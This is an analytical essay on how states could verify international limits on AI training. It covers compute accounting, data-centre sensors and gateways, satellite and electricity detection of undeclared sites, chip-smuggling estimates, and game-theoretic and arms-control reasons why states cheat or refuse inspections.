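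Baker and colleagues suggested in 2025 that developers could avoid the problem by converting models to whole numbers, but more recent work suggests this may be unnecessary. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting the exact outputs of language models on four types of Nvidia chip, including the A100 and the H100, without specially modified software. The checker has to know the hardware, the software versions, the model's weights and how the operator divided the work among chips. Most of these stay fixed while a model is running, but the batch size (the number of requests the chips process together) changes, so the operator would have to keep recording it.

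*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses recomputation to let commercial customers check whether a supplier did the training or inference they paid for. The scheme divides the work into blocks and reruns some of them in a protected part of a computer, allowing for small numerical differences. Different machines can check different blocks at the same time, so checking a long training run need not take long. The supplier calculates its own hashes, but rival governments would both want to watch that step.

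Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the records would add about 0.01% to the cost of running a model. The larger difficulty is that customers may not want anyone to keep their prompts, and some AI companies promise not to. Options include deleting the records after a few days or letting large customers store their own.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs training and inference

Many proposed limits apply to training but not to inference, and the two overlap in reinforcement learning. There, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful behaviour more likely. The adjusted model then makes new attempts. Each attempt is inference, and the chips perform the same operation as when the model answers a customer. Whether an attempt counts as training depends on what the developer does with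 the output.

The amount of compute a training run appears to use depends on whether inference done for training is counted. As a rule of thumb, generating a token (a word or part of one) takes about two operations per model parameter, and training on a token takes about six. Suppose a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on one of them. Generation takes 20 units of compute and training takes 6, so inference is about 77% of the total. The run would count as 6 units under a treaty that covered only the adjustment of weights, but 26 under one that covered the whole process. Negotiators could settle this by specifying that inference done for training counts towards the limit.

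Inspectors would still have to work out what a computation was for. A power meter is poorly suited to this because it can't show where an output went. Recomputation works better because it uses code, saved copies of the model and records of the training data, which can show this. But reinforcement learning makes recomputation harder too, because the test for randomly ordered data assumes that the data existed before training began, and in reinforcement learning the model often produces its data during training. Baker and colleagues write that inspectors might have to check how the model generated the data instead.

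### Accounting for the rest of the computing

To check whether a declaration is complete, inspectors compare the total computing a site did with the total the declared work required. Both figures are hard to get. A chip can run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of its peak speed, depending on the task, the hardware and the skill of the programmers.

In a hypothetical case, a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its operator declares 10^25 FLOP of work. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak, that work took about 7.0 million chip-hours, and nearly all the site's chip-hours are accounted for. If they ran at 50%, it took only 5.6 million, and the chips could have done another 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in the remaining time, almost enough to train DeepSeek-V3. Whether the site looks honest therefore depends on the inspectors' estimate of efficiency, just as whether the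 Soviet Union appeared to have broken the nuclear test limit depended on a conversion factor.

Sensors could help inspectors check what a data centre is doing, because different kinds of work draw power in different patterns. Inspectors could compare the pattern they measure with the one they would expect from the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses measurements from a real Nvidia H200, taken with current sensors from Amodo Design. It cites a set of recordings from that type of chip that covers training, inference and non-AI work, including some training hidden inside declared customer service. This idea most needed work on real hardware, though a data centre is harder to measure than one chip.

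Baker and colleagues expect that precise accounting may require a sensor for every chip, or millions in total. A single meter for each rack of servers would be much cheaper, but it would also measure the power used by other equipment, making the result less certain. The inspectors would have to trust the readings, and the operator would have to trust that the sensors weren't spying devices. Since the sensors can be simple, both sides could agree on an open design and take apart a random sample to check them.

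### On-chip features

Some AI chips already contain security features that could help inspectors. Secure boot is meant to let a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area, and the chip can sign a statement about which program ran there. The UK AI Security Institute used versions of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety evaluations without exposing private information. The pilot was a more cooperative setting than an arms-control agreement.

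Harack and colleagues think that confidential computing could allow checks to start quickly, because some leading chips already have it. Baker and colleagues are more sceptical, and the technology's record supports their doubts. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using the technology to confirm what AI chips have run still requires research and development. It cites an earlier finding that confidential computing did not yet work across several AI chips at once, as large training runs would require, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would add this.

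The inspectors would also have to trust the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it. American inspectors would be relying on Huawei in some Chinese data centres, and Chinese inspectors on Nvidia in American ones. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. If the chips' existing features proved too weak, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and new chips would take several years to become a meaningful share of the total.

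### Separate devices and limits on communication

Separate devices avoid much of this problem, because engineers can design them for security and add them to existing data centres. Harack and colleagues think engineers might produce and install some within several months if they focused on it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labour.

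The design does not require either side to trust the other's processors. Glass splitters divide the light in the optical cables, so the operator can see every hash sent to the inspectors and confirm that they receive nothing else. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

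The design still needs testing on real equipment. A simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point out that commercial systems already process traffic at such speeds. More importantly, the gateway checks only what enters and leaves the building, so it doesn't directly monitor work that stays inside.

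A tap between the chips would capture more but be much harder to build. Links between AI chips carry terabytes per second, and the equipment is often proprietary or part of the same package as the chip. Even on the slower connections between servers, a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. Inspectors would have to keep only samples, and Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program.

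An agreement could restrict communication between groups of servers instead of recording it. Large training runs usually need these groups to exchange far more data than they need to answer customers. Scher and Thiergart explored networking equipment that would cap bandwidth at a level between the two. Switches that control bandwidth are ordinary products, so the difficulty would be getting one that both governments trust and making sure that the servers have no other connection. The cap would also become less useful if developers learned to train well across distant data centres, where less communication is possible. Harack and colleagues assume that they will. Reinforcement learning further blurs the distinction between training and answering customers, since so much of it is inference.

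### Physical inspection

Inspectors who visit a declared site can count chips, install cameras, trace cables and look for unmetered generators, all with existing technology. Security cameras are already standard in data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, compares buildings with their declared designs and visits during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

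These visits require less trust in complicated hardware than any other method, because people can see much of what they are checking. Inspectors would still need cameras and seals that reveal tampering. The host also has to trust the visitors, and in nuclear inspections its representatives accompany them throughout. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) includes on-site inspection among its mechanisms but assesses only their technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections that might make a state refuse.

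Physical inspection alone can't reveal what a chip is calculating, but the other methods depend on it. The gateway is useful only if no other cable leaves the building, and a power meter is useful only if the building has no other power supply. One failure of inspection could therefore undermine several methods.

### How soon this could be ready

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules on AI development and use in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They rate such rules as unverifiable if adopted at the time of the report, but verifiable after five years of work. One way to verify them would be to combine new monitoring hardware in data centres with the neutral facility for private checks. They reach their conclusion about verification under unfavourable assumptions: that developers can train models across many small sites with little loss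 of efficiency, that methods improve quickly, and that intelligence agencies and armed forces use AI for secret work that the treaty must also cover.

But the few years count from the start of a serious effort. Baker and colleagues reported $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one major family of monitoring devices, and a further $2–10 million expected in 2025 for related hardware. Those are small sums for equipment meant to satisfy two rival governments. Technical work in 2026 has made progress on parts of the system, such as repeating a computation exactly, but the gateway still needs a hardware demonstration. Amodei feared in September that a dangerous swarm of AI agents could appear within six to twelve months. If he is right, a system that takes several years would come too late, and governments would have to begin with inspections, interviews and intelligence.

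AI in weapons and other mobile devices is harder to check than AI in data centres. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited extent today, and still only to a limited extent after five years of serious effort. They attribute this to technical limits and political sensitivity. Unlike a data centre, which stays in one place and can send its records to a neutral facility, a drone moves, may work without any connection, and would expose its other military secrets to an inspector who opened it. An agreement might therefore let inspectors check how a military model was trained in a declared data centre, but not how the armed forces use it in a drone.

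## Finding data centres and chips that were not declared

Gateways, power sensors and recomputation work only at sites that inspectors know about. A state could obey every rule at those sites and train a forbidden model at an undeclared one. Anthropic's claim that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo applies mostly to undeclared sites. Whether it is true depends on how large a site the training requires.

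A training run may last only weeks, but it needs a building and thousands of chips, which usually take longer to arrange. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from planning a data centre to opening it. Other governments can therefore look for the construction, the power supply or the chips long before training starts, and Nitze's standard requires early discovery.

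### How big a secret training run would be

Suppose that training uses 40% of an H100's peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, and that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers, networking and cooling. The length of a run is then

seconds = total FLOP / (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4)

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips would take about 145 days and draw 140 megawatts (MW). A run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips would take about 29 days and draw 14 MW. The company Khazna announced its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, as the largest in the region, with twenty halls of 5 MW each. The larger run would need more power than the whole site, and the smaller one would need about three of its halls.

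If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, in two years a developer could match the 10^25 model with a ninth of the compute. About 1,100 chips would finish the run in the same 29 days and draw 1.6 MW, roughly as much as a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. The factor of three is an assumption, and treaty limits on research would be meant to lower it.

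### What satellites can see

Satellite photographs show the equipment that a building full of chips needs, mainly cooling units, backup generators and substations, but not the chips themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, uses these features to study data centres. Analysts can estimate a site's power by counting its cooling units. For Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, this gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW, against an expected capacity of 300 MW. That is good enough to tell a huge site from a medium-sized one, but much too rough to show whether the owner has added 10,000 chips.

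Satellite images are most useful during construction, because a finished data centre looks much the same from one month to the next. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures at Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared the announcement with satellite images and found that the structures were only nearing completion around August. Before the roof goes on, an analyst may also be able to estimate how many rows of servers the owner plans to install. If a state finished its building before signing a treaty, inspectors would have to make that estimate from archived images.

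*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents assuming 1 kW each. A site of that size is conspicuous because it fits in roughly 2,000 square metres but usually needs large cooling towers or water chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

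The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin, as the paper acknowledges. It comes from one project, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite photographs best suited to sites of at least 50–100 MW and doubts that analysts could always find even those without already knowing where to look.

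These two views can be reconciled, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. If a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings and a program wrongly flags 1% of them, analysts would have to check 1,000 false leads, perhaps to find a single hidden site. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore recommends using satellites as a first filter and other methods to confirm what they find.

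Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the sites Epoch had located by the time of the paper's analysis held about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. An intelligence agency would presumably find more, since Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources. But Epoch told 404 Media, for its article *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that many data centres under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

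Thermal cameras measure heat instead of sunlight. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes them as particularly promising because computing equipment gives off a lot of heat that is difficult to mask. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that can take thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that such images show when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before its owner announces it. But SatVu is selling this service to investors, who already know which building they are interested in, while inspectors searching for undeclared data centres would not. Heat is also a poor guide to what is happening inside a building, since other industries produce it too. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu plans to apply the same approach to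 steel and cement works.

Missile silos may be the wrong comparison for undeclared data centres. A large data centre is easier to spot than a silo because it is bigger and uses far more power. A small one is more like the factories and laboratories behind a weapon, which are much harder to identify than a silo. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, describes the visual signs of nuclear weapons production as so subtle and varied that no automatic method can confirm it.

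### Electricity and other signals

Most commercial buildings use less electricity at night, while data centres use about the same amount around the clock. An investigator with access to a utility's records could look for that pattern, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also show it. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China, and an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. An AI site drawing 0.1 MW, the load of about 100 chips, would be hard to tell apart from millions of ordinary businesses.

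Utility records also require the utility's cooperation, and they leave out electricity that a site generates itself. Aerial photographs can show the generators. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, and photographs from a flight over the site in spring 2025 showed 35. But the people who commissioned that flight already knew where the data centre was.

Intercepting communications is of limited use for finding undeclared data centres, because most of the traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the site and relatively little enters or leaves. Instruments that pick up vibration, noise or radio emissions could detect underground machinery, but only from nearby. They can confirm a suspicion about a particular site but are of little use for searching a whole country.

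*How to Catch a GPU* rates each method at four sizes. The ratings below assume that the owner isn't trying to hide.

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Works partly | Fails |
| Electricity monitoring | Works | Works partly | Works partly | Fails |
| Documents, informants and interviews | Works | Works | Works partly | Works partly |

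When a state is trying to hide a site, the ratings for the three physical methods drop to "works partly" at 100,000 H100-equivalents and "fails" at every smaller size. The paper concludes that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it considers a site of the larger size difficult to conceal and calls the whole range very uncertain. Combining methods helps less here than it would if they failed for different reasons, because making a site smaller weakens nearly all of them at once.

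### Why the limit matters, and why it gets harder to enforce

Under the assumptions above, one chip performs 10^21 operations in 29 days. We can use this figure to calculate what inspectors would have to find under different treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* lists proposals that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the draft by Scher and colleagues), 10^25 (Al Ramiah and colleagues) and 10^27 (two others).

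| Banned above | Chips to reach it in 29 days | Power | Chips to reach it in a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 1,400 MW | 80,000 | 110 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 14 MW | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 80 | 0.1 MW |

If satellites can find sites that use roughly 10 MW or more, they could catch a cheat breaking the highest limit, which would take more power than that even with the work spread over a year. Breaking the lowest limit would take well under 10 MW, even for a cheat in a hurry. The middle limit is enforceable only if the cheat is in a hurry. That is plausible, since a model that takes a year to train may be out of date when it is finished, but it is an awkward assumption for a treaty to depend on.

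Better methods then shrink the target over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a project that needs *P* megawatts today will need less than 10 MW after

ln(*P*/10) / ln 3 years

For the 140 MW project this is about 2.4 years, and for the 14 MW project it is under four months. Satellites that could find sites half as large would give inspectors only about eight more months. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that every policy of this kind may have a breakdown point, a size below which nobody can enforce it. A fixed limit of 10^27 would stay easy to police, but lowering it to keep up with better methods would make violations harder to find.

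Newer chips have the same effect, because they do more work in a smaller building. Training across several distant sites might too. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes tests of a method that greatly reduces how much data the machines have to exchange, with roughly the same results as ordinary training. The tests used small models, with at most 4 billion parameters. If the method also works for the largest models, the size of any one building will be a less reliable guide to the size of the project.

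### Counting chips instead of buildings

Chips are made in far fewer places than data centres are built. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that follows, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips at each stage and follow them to a declared data centre. If this worked, they would need to find only the chips that already existed when the agreement began, instead of searching for new hidden sites indefinitely.

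Epoch has traced about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and about 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work, and uses that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This bound is not very reassuring, because a million chips could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in 29 days. But gathering them in one place would require more than a gigawatt of power, so many smaller clusters are the likelier problem.

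Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs records to look for a country that imports many more chips than its declared data centres need. A similar comparison has been made for one company. Bloomberg reported that Singapore's Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own check of its sites found equipment equal to about 86,000 (quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*, 2026). Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China. The comparison required both an import record and an inventory, and customs records don't cover chips that a country makes for itself.

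Banks are another source of information. American banks already report suspicious transactions, and Wasil and colleagues describe one such report that led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of over $100 million. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes extending the anti-money-laundering approach to the infrastructure for large training runs. This is most likely to catch private buyers, because a government can order chips from a domestic factory and pay through a domestic bank without alerting anyone abroad.

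Public documents alone reveal little. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records for July 2025 to January 2026 and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, at universities and research institutes. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Criminal investigations have turned up much larger amounts. The think tank CNAS (2025) reports that Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

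### Informants and intelligence

A whistleblower can reveal a site of any size. The engineers who run the chips know about it, and so may the contractors who installed the cooling or the people who live next door. Wasil and colleagues recommend the same kind of rewards as Scher, and cite the $83 million paid to three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. They acknowledge that a determined government could cut its employees off from inspectors. Regular in-person interviews might overcome this, but inspectors can interview only people they know about, and a smaller project employs fewer people.

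Outsiders mostly don't know how much spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations can add. Wasil and colleagues group satellites, informants and financial records together as national technical means, ways for one state to watch another with little or no cooperation. Governments know what their own agencies can do, so a president might reasonably be more confident than someone relying on public research. The president could also be less confident, because an agency that has found nothing can't easily tell whether there was anything to find.

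### China's chips

About three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to the Institute for Progress. China's share is smaller but much harder to measure, because the country gets its chips by several routes.

American companies have sold some AI chips to China legally. Epoch AI estimates that China imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, before Washington restricted it in April 2025. Epoch's central estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total and 3% of the world's. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

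Epoch based these numbers on two estimates. One used court cases and press reports about chips leaving legal supply chains, and came to about 530,000. The other used the number of sellers inside China and how much each might sell, and came to about 700,000. The close agreement is encouraging, but both estimates depend on guesses about what was never discovered. Epoch assumed that between 10% and 80% of the diversion had been detected, with a middle value of 25% based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

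This uncertainty would affect any treaty. Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Adding smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If Beijing declared 1.5 million, the declaration might be complete or might omit almost half of the chips. Even if it had no secret training to hide, Beijing might omit smuggled chips because a full list would help Washington prosecute the people who sold them.

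China's own chip production also makes the count harder. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that China meaningfully lags the United States only in compute, specifically in making AI chips at the scale it needs. But China is pursuing every layer of AI, from chips to applications, Chan (2026) told a House committee. A secret factory for frontier chips is not realistic at present, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, because such factories are too big and complex. Inspectors would still need to know how many chips the known factories have already made. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stockpiled chip dies and high-bandwidth memory before export controls took effect, so inspectors could not work out that number from component imports.

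Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries. American rules generally allowed this as of April 2026, with some restrictions on users and purposes, and Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) calls it "leakage" of foreign computing power into China. A treaty that counted only the chips on each party's territory would miss it. Rented chips may still be easier to monitor than hidden ones, because they are in a commercial data centre whose owner bills the customer. Inspectors would mainly need to identify the real customer, which satellite images cannot show, and the country hosting the data centre would have to cooperate.

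### Would a large secret project be found?

In a post defending the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that governments could probably find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. It adds that hidden chips would wear out and be hard to replace. MIRI assumes that leaders have come to believe superintelligence could kill everyone. It says such leaders would accept very intrusive inspections, spend billions on improving them and threaten to destroy the infrastructure of a state that refused. MIRI therefore sees political will as the main obstacle.

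Some chips would still go undetected. The post's author guesses that the number would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, and that this is probably too few to be a major concern. By the calculation above, 10,000 chips could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run, ten times what the draft treaty allows, in 29 days. Half a million could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time, if their owner could bring them together and keep them running. The guess therefore supports MIRI's optimism reasonably well only at its lower end.

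The AI Futures Project expects more chips to be hidden but is less worried about them. Its *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In a passage discussed under *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US government unambiguous evidence. Its middle estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the project is later found. Together, these figures imply a world total of over 100 million H100-equivalents by then, at least five times as many as today.

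Hidden chips are a bigger threat to a pause than to a slowdown. In a slowdown, declared laboratories would keep improving their models with most of the world's chips, so a secret project with 1% of them would struggle to overtake. If those laboratories had stopped, the secret project would be the only one advancing. But a pause is easier to check at the sites inspectors know about.

Sceptics doubt that compute will remain the bottleneck. One reader of *AI 2040* thinks researchers will probably discover a learning algorithm so efficient that a superhuman system could run on modest hardware. Another replies that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale. The question is unsettled, but the study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 found that about half of the new methods needed very few chips, which gives the sceptics some support. If they are right, algorithms will improve faster than the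 assumed threefold each year, and searching for large buildings could suddenly become pointless. A participant in the same discussion adds that if two governments both knew of such an algorithm, each could use it in secret, so their restraint would have to come from fear of the technology itself.

Another reader asked MIRI what would stop a drug cartel from building superintelligence after everyone else had agreed not to. MIRI replied that governments would crack down on chip smuggling and that few people have the necessary skills. That answer is fair for cartels but weaker for a state, which may have its own chip factories and can order its researchers to keep quiet. MIRI also accepts that verification would get harder once AI systems can do the research, and gives this as a main reason to reach an agreement soon.

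The AI Futures Project's estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, when inspectors would have no right to look for them. To check a future declaration, a government would therefore have to start recording who owns which chips before negotiations begin.

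## Why a state may refuse the inspections that would work

In a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly from a pause "enormous", because whoever continues while the others stop could take the lead. Yet rivals have kept agreements that each had some reason to break, and a simple game shows when this is possible.

### When cheating pays

Suppose two states face the same choice every quarter. If both keep an agreement, each gets a payoff of *R* per quarter. A state that cheats while the other complies gets more, *T*, until the other responds. After that both race openly and get *P*, the smallest of the three. Let *k* be the number of quarters that the cheating lasts, and let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff next quarter. Complying forever is worth

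*R* / (1 − δ)

Cheating is worth *T* for *k* quarters and *P* from then on, or

[*T*(1 − δ^*k*) + *P*δ^*k*] / (1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as cheating when

δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With the invented payoffs *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 will comply even if it could cheat undetected for six quarters, because 0.9^6 is 0.53. At seven quarters the figure drops to 0.48, and the government does better by cheating. With a discount factor of 0.7, it will comply if it could cheat undetected for one quarter, but not for two, because 0.7^2 is 0.49.

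A government with a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter values a payoff a year away at about 66% of the same payoff now, while one with a factor of 0.7 values it at 24%. A government could reasonably have the lower factor if it expects to lose office soon or thinks AI will settle the rivalry within months.

Cheating continues until the other government responds, even if inspectors discover it earlier. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is typically reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If inspectors discover a violation after three quarters and the president takes another four to act, *k* is seven, and even the more patient government would have cheated.

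The game also assumes that a cheat loses its advantage once the other side responds. This is reasonable for missiles, since the other side can build missiles too. But a state that secretly gets ahead in AI might use its models to stay ahead. Let *q* be the chance that its lead has become permanent by the time the other side responds, so that it goes on receiving *T*. The condition for restraint becomes

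(1 − *q*)δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

| Chance that the lead becomes permanent | Quarters of cheating that restraint survives, δ = 0.9 | The same, δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 1 |
| 25% | 3 | 1 |
| 50% or more | None | None |

In the bottom row, even a very patient government would cheat, because the penalty for getting caught is no longer large enough to deter it. Anthropic's premise is therefore right about the case it describes, but it depends on a brief lead becoming permanent. If inspectors can find a violation before that happens, *q* stays low and ordinary deterrence works. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar test, under which the most stable agreement is the one where defecting first adds least to a state's chance of winning the race. Verification probably helps because it makes a large secret lead harder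 to build.

The time available for a response can also shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it had been getting about 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less to copy as the gap closes. That is longer than the six months Scher and colleagues estimated. But Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, even while both sides are pausing. A state that breaks out later can therefore move faster, and by month 24 the follower would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

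In Gan's example, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating is worth its cost only while the catch-up time is above 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If both sides also do safety research and can verify that the other is doing it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5, because complying is then worth more to both. These dates depend on assumed payoffs, so they shouldn't be used to set the length of a treaty. But a pause plausibly gets harder to keep if it freezes models while chips accumulate. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes a five-year pause, longer than any of Gan's estimates, and a cap on new chips might matter as much to it as the limit on training.

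### The danger of letting inspectors in

In the game, better inspection is always an advantage, so it can't explain why a state that wants a deal would turn inspectors away. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer an explanation. They first show that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating, rivals could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, each side would learn of a violation immediately and could respond exactly as fast as it would have without the deal. It would lose nothing by trying, and meanwhile both sides would save the cost of an arms race. (Gan's growing stock of chips weakens this argument for AI, because a breakout late in a pause is faster than one at the start.)

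Their explanation for the rarity of arms control is that inspectors see too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore has to satisfy two conditions:

- Inspectors see enough that the host can't expect to cheat unnoticed.
- They don't see so much that their own government would do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal.

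Suppose that deterring a state from cheating requires at least a 60% chance of detection, but inspections with more than a 40% chance of detecting cheating would expose the state to attack. Then no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides, even if neither wants to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman describe how Iraq went on obstructing inspectors after the Gulf War of 1991, even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. To be sure that the programmes were over, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to his Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes but also guarded him. The United States was meanwhile helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Saddam's refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, a mistake that contributed to the war of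 2003.

With AI, too, it would be easy to mistake a refusal of inspection for proof of cheating. A state might refuse to open a data centre to inspectors because it trains forbidden models there or because it stores intercepted messages there, and outsiders could not tell which from the refusal alone. Yet some advocates of strict controls would treat the refusal as sufficient grounds for sabotaging the data centre.

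A state may also refuse inspections to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because France would have learned how poorly prepared Britain was to keep its promise of help against Germany. The head of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". A government behind in AI could have a similar reason to refuse a count of its chips.

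The naval treaties of the same period avoided the problem. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could track them. The great powers accepted limits on large warships without any inspections.

### Technologies that are hard to separate

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so "dual use" alone explains little. They look instead at two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they are likely to see other secrets in the process if integration is high.

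| | Used for a few purposes | Used throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles from 1970 | Modest prospects: warships, which states can watch from outside |
| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects: nuclear material, with intrusive inspections | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies. Five fell into the dead zone. The only arms control agreement covering any of those five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe consider flawed because of its verification problems.

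The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons show how fear of exposing secrets can rule out inspections. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. American officials insisted that the shuttle wasn't a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration considered the risk to other military and civilian secrets unacceptable. Talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Washington and Moscow signed the INF Treaty in the same period, so hostility alone doesn't explain the failures.

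Vaynman and Volpe expect controlling AI to pose "insurmountable challenges" because military AI may differ from civilian AI only in its code, and the same methods will be used in so many systems that revealing them to an inspector would be dangerous. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what they develop or possess, but acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the harm was done.

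That verdict is less decisive for a pacing agreement because it concerns military applications, and AI wasn't among the 24 technologies they tested. Their study also left out components such as microprocessors, which many pacing proposals would count. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the rest of the economy, which would make it much easier to verify.

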